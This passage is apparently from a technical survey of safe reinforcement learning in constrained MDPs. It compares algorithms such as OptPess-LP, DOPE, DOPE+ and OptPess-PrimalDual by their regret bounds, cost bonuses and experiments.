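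C-UCRL works in episodes of increasing length. In episode k it follows the baseline for h steps, updates its estimates, solves the linear program with optimistic rewards and pessimistic costs, and follows the resulting policy for (k − 1)h steps. In a run of a million steps with h = 100, there are about 141 episodes, and the baseline accounts for only 1.4 per cent of the steps. In a test with two actions, the best policy chooses the higher-reward, higher-cost action 75 per cent of the time. The learner began by choosing the two actions equally often, and its average share of the higher-cost action never rose above 75 per cent.

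C-UCRL has regret of order T^(3/4) over T steps. The analysis uses only data from the baseline steps, whose number by episode k is proportional to k. The loss per step in episode k is therefore about 1/√k, and the episode has about kh steps, so it adds about √k to the regret. The sum over K episodes is about K^(3/2), which is of order T^(3/4) because T is proportional to K². For a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while √T is 1,000.

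The analysis also requires the baseline to visit every state-action pair regularly. A vehicle that always takes the slow route wouldn't qualify, but taking the fast route a quarter of the time would be enough. Zheng and Ratliff leave open how to guarantee that the first linear program has a solution. In practice, they run the baseline until the baseline itself passes the pessimistic test. Efroni and colleagues criticise these requirements as too strong for practical use.

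Yu and colleagues also mention an earlier method, AlwaysSafe, by Simão and colleagues (2021). It avoids all violations if the learner has a suitable simplified model of the transitions, but it has no regret bound.

### OptPess-LP step by step

OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues, combines unknown transition probabilities, no violation in any episode and a regret of order √K. According to Yu and colleagues, it was the first algorithm with no violation and a regret that grows more slowly than K in this setting. Its inputs are the number of episodes K, the failure probability δ, the limit τ, the baseline π⁰ and the baseline's cost c⁰. In each episode it does the following:

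1. Count the earlier visits Nₕ(s,a) to each state-action pair at each step, and estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from them.
2. Compute the error bound βₕ(s,a) from the good event, treating pairs with no visits as if they had one.
3. Add (1 + HS)·βₕ(s,a) to each estimated cost to get the pessimistic cost c⁺ₕ(s,a).
4. Compute the optimistic reward r⁺ₕ(s,a) = r̂ₕ(s,a) + (1 + HS)·(1 + 4H/(τ − c⁰))·βₕ(s,a).
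5. Calculate C⁺(π⁰), the pessimistic cost of the baseline in the estimated model. If it is at least (τ + c⁰)/2, follow the baseline in this episode.
6. Otherwise, solve the linear program that maximises the optimistic reward R⁺(π) subject to C⁺(π) ≤ τ, and follow its solution.

The learner then records the states, actions, rewards and costs of the episode and returns to the first step. The linear program is the same size as the original, but the learner may have to solve it K times.

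In step 5 the learner may run the baseline even when it fails the pessimistic test, because the learner already knows the baseline is safe. The threshold (τ + c⁰)/2 is the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the limit. If the learner switched to the linear program as soon as C⁺(π⁰) fell to τ, the baseline might be the only policy allowed. Waiting for the midpoint leaves at least half of the slack for trying other policies, while a lower threshold would make the learner wait longer.

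In the two-route example, suppose the slow route is the baseline, with a cost of 0, K is one million, and δ is 0.05. Then the logarithmic factor Z in β is about 23.2, and the cost bonus is 7β at each of the two steps. After n runs of the slow route, its pessimistic cost is 14·√(23.2/n). The vehicle never takes the fast route until this falls below the midpoint of 0.1, which takes about 454,000 episodes.

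When the learner finally solves the linear program, the untried fast route has a pessimistic cost of about 34. The program still allows the route with a probability of about 0.003, because a policy that takes it so rarely stays within the limit. The true expected cost of this policy is about 0.001. After 100 tries of the fast route, 40 of which meet the hazard, its pessimistic cost is about 5.9 and the allowed probability rises to 0.017. Each try makes the next one more likely, and the learner stays within the limit throughout.

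### How pessimism alone can leave the learner stuck

An action's cost bonus shrinks only when the learner tries the action. If high pessimistic costs keep the learner from trying it, the bonus stays high and the learner may avoid the action forever. Reinforcement learning methods usually address this by adding a bonus to uncertain rewards, but that isn't always enough under a cost limit.

Suppose there are three routes, and the learner knows all three rewards and the costs of the slow and middle routes exactly. It has little data on the fast route, which in this variant has a true cost of 0.2:

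| Route | Expected reward | True expected cost | Pessimistic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fast | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The limit is still 0.2, so the best policy always takes the fast route and earns 1. With the pessimistic costs, the learner can take the fast route with probability at most 0.25 and must otherwise take the slow one. This mixture earns 0.625, less than the 0.7 from the middle route. The learner therefore always takes the middle route, gets no new data on the fast one, and earns 0.3 less than the best policy in every episode. An ordinary bonus for uncertain rewards would be zero, because the learner already knows the rewards.

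With a bonus of more than 0.3 on the fast route's reward, the learner would choose the mixture over the middle route and take the fast route in a quarter of its episodes. Once the new data brought the pessimistic cost below 0.5, the learner would choose the mixture without any bonus.

OptPess-LP adds such a bonus by including 4H/(τ − c⁰) in the optimistic reward. With a horizon of 2 and a slack of 0.2, the reward bonus is 41 times the cost bonus. If the fast route has a cost bonus of 0.6, its reward bonus is 24.6. This is far more than the example needs, because the formula has to work in every CMDP.

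### Why the method is safe and how much reward it loses

The good event covers all K episodes at once. When it holds, the value difference lemma implies that every policy that passes the pessimistic test is safe. In each episode the learner follows either such a policy or the baseline, so with probability at least 1 − δ no episode is unsafe.

The regret has two sources: the episodes in which the learner follows the baseline, and the optimism of the policies it chooses afterwards.

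Let K₀ be the number of baseline episodes, including any in which the learner returns to the baseline later. In each of them, C⁺(π⁰) exceeds the true cost c⁰ by at least (τ − c⁰)/2, so these gaps add up to at least K₀(τ − c⁰)/2. But every baseline episode also provides data on the state-action pairs that determine C⁺(π⁰), so the gap shrinks. Liu and colleagues show that

K₀·(τ − c⁰)/2 ≤ about H²√(S³A·K₀) + H⁴S³A,

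leaving out constants and logarithms. For large K₀ the left side would exceed the right, so K₀ can be at most about H⁴S³A / min{τ − c⁰, (τ − c⁰)²}. Apart from logarithms, this doesn't depend on K. Each of these episodes loses at most H in reward.

In the remaining episodes, the pessimistic costs may exclude the optimal policy π*. The proof therefore uses the mixture of π* and the baseline described earlier. Write D for the slack τ − c⁰, and B for the expected total of the error bounds β along a run of π* in the estimated model. The pessimistic cost of π* is at most 2(1 + HS)B above its true cost, so the mixture can give π* a weight of at least

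D / ( D + 4(1 + HS)B ).

The enlarged bonus makes up for the missing weight. The optimistic reward of π* satisfies

R⁺(π*) ≥ R* + 4H(1 + HS)B/D ≥ R*·( D + 4(1 + HS)B ) / D,

where the last step uses the fact that R* is at most H. Multiplying this by the weight of π* gives at least R*. The linear program chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward, so R⁺(πₖ) is also at least R*.

The loss R* − R(πₖ) is therefore at most R⁺(πₖ) − R(πₖ), the amount by which the learner overestimates the reward of its own policy. This overestimate comes mainly from the bonuses on the state-action pairs that πₖ is likely to visit. If the learner greatly overestimates the reward of one of these pairs, it soon visits the pair and corrects the estimate.

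The size of the total comes from summing β over all visits. On the nth visit to a pair, β is proportional to 1/√n, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. At each step, the learner divides K visits among S·A pairs. The sum is largest if it divides them evenly, which gives 2√(SAK) per step and 2H√(SAK) for all H steps. Multiplying by the main part of the reward bonus, 4H²S/(τ − c⁰), gives the rate in the theorem. The full proof also replaces actual visits with expected ones and includes errors in the transition probabilities, but neither changes the rate.

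### The regret bound and its factors

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem of Liu and colleagues states that with probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP has no violation in any episode and

regret ≤ H³√(S³AK) / (τ − c⁰) + H⁵S³A / min{ τ − c⁰, (τ − c⁰)² }.

The second term covers the baseline episodes, and the first covers all the others. The factor √K means that the average loss per episode falls like 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. One factor of H in the first term counts the steps of an episode. Another comes from the future cost in the pessimistic bonus, and the third from the reward that the mixture can lose by following the baseline. The number of states contributes a factor of S because the bonus allows for a separate error in each next-state probability, and a further √S because more states mean more pairs to explore. The factor 1/(τ − c⁰) makes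 the bound larger when there is little slack for experiments.

| Algorithm | What the learner knows in advance | Regret | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Nothing about the process | √K | √K |
| C-UCRL | Transition probabilities and a safe baseline | T^(3/4) | 0 |
| OptPess-LP | A safe baseline and its cost | √K / (τ − c⁰) | 0 |

The table shows only how the bounds depend on the number of episodes K or steps T and, for OptPess-LP, on the slack. C-UCRL's bound is for long-run averages, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

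No algorithm can improve on the factor √K in general. Yu and colleagues point to the lower bound for ordinary Markov decision processes, which is of order H^(1.5)·√(SAK) and also applies to CMDPs. There is much more room to improve the other factors. With 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and a slack of 1, the bound for OptPess-LP is about 4,500 times this lower bound.

For the same CMDP, the first term is about 5.7 million times √K. The learner can't lose more than 20 per episode, so this term is informative only after about 80 billion episodes. The bound on the number of baseline episodes is also about 80 billion. Both figures come from a worst-case analysis with very large bonuses. DOPE and DOPE+ keep the same basic design but use smaller bonuses.

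### When the baseline is close to the limit

A baseline with very little slack makes the bound large even if much safer policies exist. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) show how a learner can avoid much of this loss. They let the rewards change from episode to episode but keep the transition probabilities and expected costs fixed, as before.

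They build on S-OPS, an earlier algorithm by Stradi and colleagues that experiments without first testing the baseline in the estimated model. It selects a promising policy, computes an upper bound w on that policy's cost, and follows the policy with probability

(τ − c⁰) / (w − c⁰)

if w is above the limit. Otherwise it follows the baseline. The expected cost of this mixture is at most τ. Since no run can cost more than H, w never has to be greater than H. In the two-route example, w is at most 2, so the learner can take the fast route with probability 0.2/2 = 0.1 before it has any data on it. OptPess-LP has no such cap on the pessimistic cost, and it doesn't use its knowledge of c⁰ directly in the linear program.

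Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses this kind of mixing to search for a safer baseline. It finds a policy with at least half of the largest possible slack ζ after about 1/((τ − c⁰)ζ) episodes, without violating the limit during the search. It then uses that policy as the baseline for the remaining episodes. Leaving out the factors for states, actions and horizon, its regret is of order

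√K/ζ + 1/((τ − c⁰)ζ).

Suppose the baseline has a slack of 0.01, the safest policy has a slack of 0.2, and there are a million episodes. A bound of √K/(τ − c⁰) is then 100,000, while the MA-OPS bound is 5,500, of which only 500 comes from the baseline's small slack. Zuo and Stradi also prove a matching lower bound for their setting, so no learner that stays safe in every episode can improve the dependence on K or on either slack by more than logarithmic factors.

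## How small can the margins be made?

OptPess-LP adds (1 + HS)·β to every estimated cost. The factor HS assumes the worst case, in which all S next-state probabilities are wrong by β at once and each error changes the future cost by H, the largest possible amount. Most processes are far from this worst case. DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration) replaces the first assumption with tighter bounds on the probability errors. Its successor, DOPE+, also uses a tighter bound on how much those errors can change the future cost.

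### Error bounds that depend on the probability

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same β for a next state with probability 0.5 as for one with probability 0.001, although the observed frequency of a rare event varies much less. The empirical Bernstein inequality takes this into account. Bura and colleagues use it to bound the error in the estimate p̂ of a next-state probability after n visits by

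βᵖ(s′) = √( 4·p̂(1 − p̂)·L / n ) + 14L / (3n), where L = ln(2SAHK / δ).

The first term contains the variance p̂(1 − p̂), which is small for rare or almost certain events. The second term doesn't depend on p̂ but shrinks faster as n grows.

The pessimistic cost needs the sum of these errors over all next states. The S probabilities add up to 1, so their square roots add up to at most √S. The main part of the sum is therefore at most 2√(SL/n), while Hoeffding's inequality gives S times β. This is how DOPE saves a factor of about √S. Its pessimistic cost is

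c⁺ = ĉ + βᶜ + H·Σ βᵖ(s′),

where βᶜ covers the error in the cost itself and the sum runs over next states.

For a CMDP with 50 states, 4 actions, 20 steps per episode, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, OptPess-LP adds 17.8 to the cost of a state-action pair visited 100,000 times. DOPE adds 5.7 if all 50 next states are equally likely, and 1.2 if the next state is always the same. All three margins exceed the most a single step can cost.

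### The extended linear program

DOPE doesn't use the estimated transition probabilities directly. Like OptCMDP, it chooses a policy and a plausible model together. This seems to need a product of two unknowns, the frequency of a state-action pair and the probability of the next state. The extended linear program avoids the product by treating it as a single variable:

zₕ(s,a,s′) = the probability that, at step h, the process is in s, the learner takes a, and the next state is s′.

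With r⁺ for the optimistic reward, the program is:

```
maximise    Σ zₕ(s,a,s′) · r⁺ₕ(s,a)                     optimistic reward

subject to  Σ zₕ(s,a,s′) · c⁺ₕ(s,a) ≤ τ                 pessimistic cost

            Σ zₕ(s,a,s′) = Σ zₕ₋₁(s′,a′,s)              flow, for every s and h = 2, …, H

            Σ z₁(s,a,s′) = μ(s)                         start, for every s

            zₕ(s,a,s′) ≤ (p̂ + βᵖ) · Σ_y zₕ(s,a,y)       upper bound, for every s, a, s′ and h

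            zₕ(s,a,s′) ≥ (p̂ − βᵖ) · Σ_y zₕ(s,a,y)       lower bound, for every s, a, s′ and h

            zₕ(s,a,s′) ≥ 0                              for every s, a, s′ and h
```

In the flow and start equations, the sums on the left run over a and s′. The sum over y is the frequency of the pair (s,a), which is the ordinary occupancy measure, and the learner computes its policy from it as before. Dividing zₕ(s,a,s′) by this sum gives the chosen model's probability of moving to s′, which the upper and lower bounds keep within βᵖ of its estimate.

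The program has S²AH variables instead of SAH. For the CMDP with 50 states, the number of flow and start equations stays at 1,000, but there are 400,000 new upper and lower bounds.

The program can safely choose the most favourable model if the cost bonus is large enough. In the two-route example, with an estimated hazard rate of 0.36 and an error bound of 0.043, the program can use a rate of 0.317. The true rate may be as high as 0.403, so the bonus has to cover the full difference of 0.086. With a bonus of that size, the constraint becomes 0.403x ≤ 0.2, the same as when the learner raises the estimated hazard rate by 0.043.

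Bura and colleagues overlook this doubling in their proof. They assume that the true model and the chosen one are at most βᵖ apart, although the two can lie on opposite sides of the estimate. Yu and colleagues allow for 2βᵖ and therefore quote DOPE's bonus with 2H in place of H. However, the original H is enough. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting H/2 from every future cost doesn't change the difference in expected future cost between the two models. The future costs then lie between −H/2 and H/2, so their largest possible absolute value is halved, which cancels the factor of 2.

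The bonus is smaller because of the Bernstein bounds, not the choice of model. With the same pessimistic cost, the ordinary linear program for the estimated model would also return only safe policies. Bura and colleagues use the extra optimism for exploration because they found that the reward bonus alone did too little to offset the pessimistic costs. DOPE also keeps a reward bonus, which is roughly H/(τ − c⁰) times the cost bonus.

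### A bonus that can grow with more data

DOPE follows its baseline for a fixed number of episodes, K₀, and relies on the linear program from then on. The proof requires the baseline to keep passing the pessimistic test after episode K₀, so the bonus on a state-action pair must never increase, but Yu and colleagues point out that it can.

Suppose there are three states, L is 20, and all of the first 100 visits to a pair led to the same next state. The estimated variance is zero, and the sum of the βᵖ is 2.80. If the next visit leads somewhere else, the variance becomes positive and the sum rises to 2.95. The program could then have no solutions left, and DOPE has no rule for that case. This flaw could stop the learner from continuing, but any policy the program does return is still safe.

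The repair is to replace the sum by an upper bound that depends only on the number of visits:

E(n) = 2√( Sℓ / (n − 1) ) + 14Sℓ / (3(n − 1)), where ℓ = ln(HSAK / δ).

This doesn't change the rate of the regret bound, because the proof already used the same inequality. But in practice it removes the advantage of predictable transitions. In the example with 50 states, the bonus for a pair that always leads to the same next state rises from 1.2 back to 5.7, or to 11.3 with the factor 2H. Returning to the baseline whenever the program has no solution, as OptPess-LP does, would keep the smaller bonus and also be safe.

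### Why the future cost can't vary by H at every step

Suppose a coin toss at the first step of a 30-step process decides whether the other 29 steps all cost 1 or all cost 0. The future cost after the toss is 29 or 0, so its variance is 29²/4, or about 210. The toss fixes all later costs, so the variance at every later step is zero. A process can't have a variance this large at every step, because its total cost never exceeds 30.

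The law of total variance makes this precise. Let vₕ be the variance of the future cost over the possible next states at step h. Averaged over runs, the sum of the vₕ is at most the variance of the sum of expected costs along a run. Any difference comes from the random starting state and the policy's random choices of action. Bounding each vₕ separately by H² gives a bound of H³ on the sum, or 27,000 when H is 30. Yu and colleagues prove a bound of 2H², which is 1,800 for the same H.

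This matters because only the spread of the future cost can turn an error in the transition probabilities into an error in the expected cost. If all next states had the same future cost, mixing up their probabilities would do no harm. Combined with the Bernstein bounds, the main part of the error at step h is at most about 4√(S·ℓ·vₕ/n). If every pair has n visits, the total error depends on the sum of the √vₕ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

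Σ √vₕ ≤ √( H · Σ vₕ ) ≤ √( H · 2H² ) = √2 · H^1.5.

Using H for each √vₕ would give H². The law of total variance therefore saves a factor of order √H.

A linear program needs a fixed bonus for each state-action pair, but the variances depend on the policy it has yet to choose. DOPE+ therefore uses the following bonus for transition errors:

U = 8√H·E(n) + 4S√(HA/K) + ( 2√(HK/A)·ℓ + η ) / (n − 1),

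η = (19HS + 2H^1.5·S + 10⁴·H²S²)·ℓ².

The main coefficient changes from 2H in the repaired DOPE to 8√H, which is smaller only for horizons above 16. At a horizon of 30, it falls from 60 to about 44. The second term doesn't shrink with more visits, but it is smaller for a learner that plans for more episodes. The last term doesn't affect the rate for large K, although its constant is enormous.

### What the regret bounds promise

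All three algorithms guarantee with high probability that there is no violation in any episode. The table gives the part of each regret bound that grows with K, without constants and logarithms. The last column evaluates this part for the CMDP with 50 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, using a baseline with a slack of 1.

| | Regret | Multiple of √K |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK) / (τ − c⁰) | 5,700,000 |
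| DOPE | H³√(S²AK) / (τ − c⁰) | 800,000 |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5·√(S²AK) / (τ − c⁰) | 179,000 |
| Lower bound without constraints | H^1.5·√(SAK) | 1,265 |

The bound for DOPE+ is still about 140 times the lower bound. A factor of H/(τ − c⁰), which is 20 here, comes from the constraint. If the slack is a fixed share of the horizon, this factor is constant and DOPE+ has the best possible dependence on H. The remaining factor is √S. The lower bound comes from problems in which the constraint never matters, so it doesn't show whether a safe learner could avoid that factor.

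The initial phase also becomes shorter. The bound on the number of baseline episodes is of order H⁴S²A/(τ − c⁰)² for DOPE and H³S²A/(τ − c⁰)² for DOPE+. In the same CMDP, these formulas give 1.6 billion episodes for DOPE and 80 million for DOPE+, compared with 80 billion for OptPess-LP.

However, these rates rank the algorithms only for extremely long runs. The theorem for DOPE+ also contains a term, H⁵S³A/(τ − c⁰)², that doesn't grow with K. Here that term is 1.6 trillion, and the part that grows with √K exceeds it only after 80 trillion episodes. DOPE's proof contains a similar term, S⁴H⁹A/(τ − c⁰)², which is eight million times larger, but its stated bound omits it.

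### Experiments with DOPE

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP, OptCMDP and AlwaysSafe in three simulated environments, averaging results over 20 runs. They report that nobody had implemented OptPess-LP or OptCMDP before.

The first environment has three states in a circle. In each of six steps, the learner either moves to the next state, with no reward or cost, or stays, which earns a reward equal to the state's number and has a cost of 1. The cost limit is 3. (The paper calls the earnings a cost to be minimised, but then always moving would be optimal and the limit would be irrelevant.) Starting from state 1, the best policy moves to state 3 and stays there three times, earning 9.

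The second environment is a video stream with a buffer of up to 20 packets. A fast service adds a packet with probability 0.9 and a slow one with probability 0.1, while playback removes packets at random. The aim is to avoid an empty buffer over ten steps while using the fast service at most five times on average. The third is a shop that can store six items and decides how many to order each day for a week. The aim is to maximise revenue while keeping purchase and storage costs within a limit.

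The researchers' baseline was the best policy for a much lower limit. The paper gives this limit as a fifth of the real one in some places and a tenth in others. In the circle, a baseline at a fifth of the limit stays in state 3 only 0.6 times on average and earns 1.8, so every episode with it loses 7.2.

| Learner | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Large in all three environments | Low, and below DOPE's in the stream and the shop |
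| AlwaysSafe (circle only) | None | Kept growing in proportion to K |
| OptPess-LP | None | High, with long periods on the baseline |
| DOPE | None | Linear during the baseline phase, then close to √K |

OptCMDP has low regret partly because it violates the limit. A policy that exceeds the limit can earn more reward than the best safe policy, which reduces the total regret.

AlwaysSafe needs a CMDP in which the features that matter for safety can be separated from the rest. The circle qualifies because staying costs 1 in every state. A learner that stays with probability 0.5 at each step therefore has an expected cost of 3, whatever its estimate of the transitions. AlwaysSafe combines knowledge of the safety features with OptCMDP's optimistic choice of model and a heuristic tightening of the constraint. Its original experiments compared the expected performance of its policies with the optimum.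 Bura and colleagues object that this comparison can hide a large regret. A gap of 0.01 per episode adds up to 1,000 over 100,000 episodes.

OptPess-LP's formulas predict its poor result in the circle. With 100,000 episodes, δ = 0.01 and a baseline at a fifth of the limit, it would need about 213,000 visits to each pair that the baseline uses before trying anything else. DOPE would need about 5,500, because the transitions in the circle are deterministic, which makes the main Bernstein term zero. The two algorithms differ in their error bounds, their choice of model and their rule for leaving the baseline, so the experiments can't show how much the double optimism contributes.

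The paper also presents the change in DOPE's regret after K₀ episodes as confirmation of the theory. But DOPE follows the baseline until K₀ by design, so its regret has to grow linearly until then. A less cautious baseline reduced the regret slightly.

### DOPE+ against DOPE

Yu and colleagues used a random version of the circle with 30 steps. One action has a reward and cost of 0 and moves to the next state with probability 0.2. The other has a cost of 1, moves on with probability 0.8, and gives a reward of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 depending on the state. The limit was 18, and the baselines were random policies with an expected cost below 15. Over 200,000 episodes and five runs with δ = 0.01, neither algorithm violated the limit, and DOPE+ had the lower regret.

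The researchers counted regret only once the learners' linear programs had a solution, which leaves out the initial phase, when both followed the baseline. The result therefore doesn't show which algorithm would have less regret if it were counted from the start.

The circles and the video stream are also mild tests of safety. Their cost depends only on the action, so errors in the transition probabilities affect a policy's expected cost only if the policy chooses actions according to the state. Of the four environments, only the shop has a cost that also depends on the state.

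### Testing the theoretical constants

The bonuses in the theorems can be calculated directly, for example with 3 states, 2 actions, 30 steps, a baseline with a slack of 6, 100 million episodes and δ = 0.01. If all estimates are exact, only the bonuses keep the learner on its baseline. The table shows how many visits each state-action pair used by the baseline needs in that case before the learner can leave the baseline.

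| Learner | Next state certain | Two next states, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | 27 million | 27 million |
| DOPE | 71,000 | 1.9 million |
| DOPE+ | 340 billion | 340 billion |

For OptPess-LP, the cost bonus is 91·√(32.1/n), since 1 + HS is 91 and Z is 32.1. The bonus summed over 30 steps has to fall to 3, half of the slack, which requires n = 27 million visits. If the algorithm left the baseline as soon as the baseline passed the pessimistic test, 6.6 million visits would be enough. Part of DOPE's advantage in the table therefore comes from its rule for when to leave the baseline.

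DOPE+ has the best rate and by far the largest bonus. A learner can visit a pair at any given step at most once per episode, so it cannot collect 340 billion visits in 100 million episodes. Almost all of the bonus comes from the term 10⁴·H²S²·ℓ². The factor 10⁴ arises because the proof bounds a small second-order error by multiplying two error bounds, each with the constants 6 and 94, and (6 + 94)² is 10,000. A more careful proof could probably make this factor much smaller.

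With the settings of the DOPE+ experiment, the same term, η/(n − 1), is about 196,000 per step even after 200,000 visits, although a whole episode can't cost more than 30. The linear program would have had no solution until the baseline had run for at least 65 billion episodes. The learner in the experiment almost certainly used much smaller bonuses, but the paper doesn't mention scaling them down.

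Bura and colleagues state that they ran all algorithms with their original confidence intervals and didn't scale those of OptPess-LP and OptCMDP. For DOPE they took K₀, the number of baseline episodes, from their theorem, which gives only an order of magnitude. If the baseline's cost is a fifth of the limit, the formula without constants and logarithms gives about 4,000 episodes for the circle and 550,000 for the video stream. They don't state which constant they used.

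A learner with scaled-down bonuses no longer has the theorem's guarantee. In the setting of the table, OptPess-LP's β limits the probability that a single estimate fails to about 2·exp(−32), which is small enough for a union bound over all estimates. Dividing β by 10 raises this limit to 2·exp(−0.32), or 1.45, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The learner may well remain safe, since the factors H and S still allow for worst cases that rarely occur together, but the evidence for this is then a small number of simulated runs in a particular environment. Choosing the scale by trial and error also requires a simulator, because in a real process a bonus that is too small is first noticed when the learner produces an unsafe policy.

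Even without scaling, the bound on an algorithm's failure probability can be larger than the δ that a user enters. OptPess-LP is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, DOPE with 1 − 5δ and DOPE+ with 1 − 14δ. For δ = 0.01, these probabilities are at least 99, 95 and 86 per cent.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Yu and colleagues published DOPE+ in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2025. Later work has mostly reduced other parts of the bound or changed the problem. For instance, the MA-OPS algorithm by Zuo and Stradi reduces the loss caused by a baseline close to the limit. Tighter error bounds can't remove this loss.

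All three algorithms in the table keep a separate count for every state-action pair, which is a problem when there are many states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) replaces the counts with a linear model based on features of the states and actions. Its learner also avoids violations in every episode, and its regret grows more slowly than K. The number of episodes in which it uses the known safe policy grows only logarithmically with K, so their share tends to zero.

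Liu, Li and Yang remove the extra factor of S for relaxed feasibility by allowing some violations. Their learner may exceed the limit while it collects data, so the result doesn't close the √S gap for DOPE+.

The variance argument can also be taken further than in DOPE+, which uses the same bound of 2H² for every process. Many processes have much less variance, so a bound that depends on each process's variance can be smaller. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves a regret bound that depends on the variance of the safe policies and on how hard it is to identify unsafe actions. Its constraints limit the expected cost at each step separately, so a low cost at one step can't offset a high cost at another. The learner doesn't need to know a safe policy in advance, but it may exceed the limits while exploring, and the theorem bounds only the total excess.

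## What can be done when no safe policy is known?

A learner without a safe baseline can't guarantee a safe first episode, but it can learn to stop exceeding the limit. In the earlier example of two unmarked routes, one has no cost and the other leads to the hazard with probability 0.6, while the limit is 0.2. Suppose the learner takes each route 220 times. With probability at least 95 per cent, both estimated hazard rates are then within 0.1 of the true ones, so the learner can identify the safe route. The 220 runs on the hazardous route each exceed the limit by 0.4, for a total hard violation of 88. If the learner then takes only the safe route, the total stays at 88 however many episodes follow.

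When no safe policy is known, the best possible guarantee is that the total violation doesn't grow with the number of episodes. This learner achieves that by testing first and acting safely afterwards. An older approach allows early violations and makes up for them later by staying below the limit.

### Paying back early violations

The second approach comes from work on bandits, problems in which each decision affects only the current round. In the algorithm of Liu, Shi and colleagues, the learner sees the current cost of every action before it chooses, so it only has to learn the rewards. At every round, the expected total cost so far should stay within the allowance so far. This requirement is stricter than a limit on the final total but weaker than a limit on every policy.

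The learner keeps a running total Q, which works like a queue. In each round the cost and a margin Δ join the queue, the limit τ leaves it, and Q can't fall below zero:

Q ← max{ 0, Q + cost + Δ − τ }.

Dividing Q by a scale η gives λ, the weight on each unit of cost. The learner takes the action with the highest reward minus λ times its cost, so a larger Q penalizes high-cost actions more.

The original two-route example shows the effect. Suppose the learner knows the rewards of 1 and 0.5 and the expected costs of 0.4 and 0, uses a fixed margin of 0.1, and sets η to 1. It then takes the fast route whenever the price is below 1.25.

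| Episodes | Price in each episode | Route | Total cost minus total allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 | Fast | 1.0 |
| 6–8 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 | Slow | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1.2 | Fast | 0.6 |
| 10–12 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 | Slow | 0 |
| 13 | 1.2 | Fast | 0.2 |
| 14–16 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.3 | Slow | −0.4 |

The first five episodes are unsafe because the price starts at zero. After that, the learner takes the fast route once in every four episodes, at an average cost of 0.1. This is 0.1 below the real limit, so the learner gradually offsets the early excess, and from episode 14 on the total stays within the allowance. With no margin, the learner would end up alternating between the routes at an average cost of 0.2, and an excess of at least 1.2 would remain.

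A fixed margin of 0.1 reduces the average reward from 0.75 to 0.625 for as long as the learner runs. Liu, Shi and colleagues therefore shrink the margin like 1/√t in round t. They also let η grow like √t, so the price changes in ever smaller steps. A larger η means that Q must be larger to produce the same price, so without a margin the accumulated excess could grow like √t. The shrinking margins add up to a multiple of √t that is large enough to cancel this growth.

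With one constraint, the bound on the expected total excess after t rounds has the form max{0, B − √t}, where B depends only on the slack. For a slack of 0.1, B is about 5,144, so the bound reaches zero after about 26 million rounds.

### OptPess-PrimalDual

Liu and colleagues extend this method to CMDPs, where the learner also has to estimate costs and transition probabilities. Their algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, requires a number c⁰ below τ that is the expected cost of some policy, but it doesn't require the policy itself. For the two unmarked routes, c⁰ is 0 if one of them is known to be free of hazards, even if nobody knows which.

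In episode k the learner does the following:

1. Estimate the model by counting, as in OptPess-LP. Add the bonus (1 + HS)·βₕ(s,a) to each estimated reward, and subtract the same bonus from each estimated cost.
2. Compute the price λₖ = Qₖ/ηₖ, where ηₖ = (τ − c⁰)·H·√k.
3. Use backward induction to find the policy πₖ with the highest optimistic reward minus λₖ times its optimistic cost, and follow it for the episode.
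4. Set Qₖ₊₁ = max{ 0, Qₖ + C̃ₖ + Δₖ − τ }, where C̃ₖ is the optimistic cost of πₖ in the estimated model, or zero if that cost is negative.

The margin is

Δₖ = 5H²√(S³A) · (ℓₖ + 1) / √(k·ℓₖ), where ℓₖ = ln(16·S²·A·H·k / δ).

Apart from logarithms, it shrinks like 1/√k.

Underestimating costs makes the unknown safe policy look safe from the start, because on the good event no policy's optimistic cost is above its true cost. With pessimistic costs, the safe policy would look unsafe until the learner had tried its actions many times, which it might never do. With optimistic costs, a high enough penalty on cost always leads the learner to policies whose estimated costs are below the safe policy's or only slightly above. If one of them has a high true cost, the data from following it raise its estimated cost. The margin then has to make up for the underestimates.

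### Why the margins cancel the errors

The update in step 4 implies that C̃ₖ − τ is at most Qₖ₊₁ − Qₖ − Δₖ. Adding this up over K episodes, and allowing for the difference between true and optimistic costs, gives

Σₖ ( C(πₖ) − τ ) ≤ Σₖ ( C(πₖ) − C̃ₖ ) + Q_K₊₁ − Σₖ Δₖ.

The first sum on the right is the total estimation error. Summing the bonuses over all visits, as for OptPess-LP, bounds it by about 8H²√(S³A·K·ℓ_K).

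The second term, the final value of Q, can't grow much faster than the scale η. The safe policy's optimistic cost is at most c⁰, and πₖ can have a higher one only if its extra reward is at least λₖ times the extra cost. The extra reward is at most 2H, so C̃ₖ is at most c⁰ + 2H/λₖ. Once the margin is below half the slack, Q therefore falls whenever λₖ is above roughly 8H/(τ − c⁰). Multiplying this threshold by η bounds Q by about 8H² √K, plus a constant for its growth in the early episodes.

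The last sum is easy to calculate because the margin is the derivative of 10H²√(S³A·k·ℓₖ) with respect to k, so the margins add up to at least 10H²√(S³A·K·ℓ_K) minus a constant. Eight tenths of this cancels the estimation errors. The other two tenths exceed 8H²√K whenever S³A·ℓ_K is above 16, which is true even with two states and two actions, so the total violation stays below a constant. The amount by which they exceed it also grows like √K, so for large enough K the same inequality gives a total violation of zero, as in the bandit problem. The theorem states only the constant bound.

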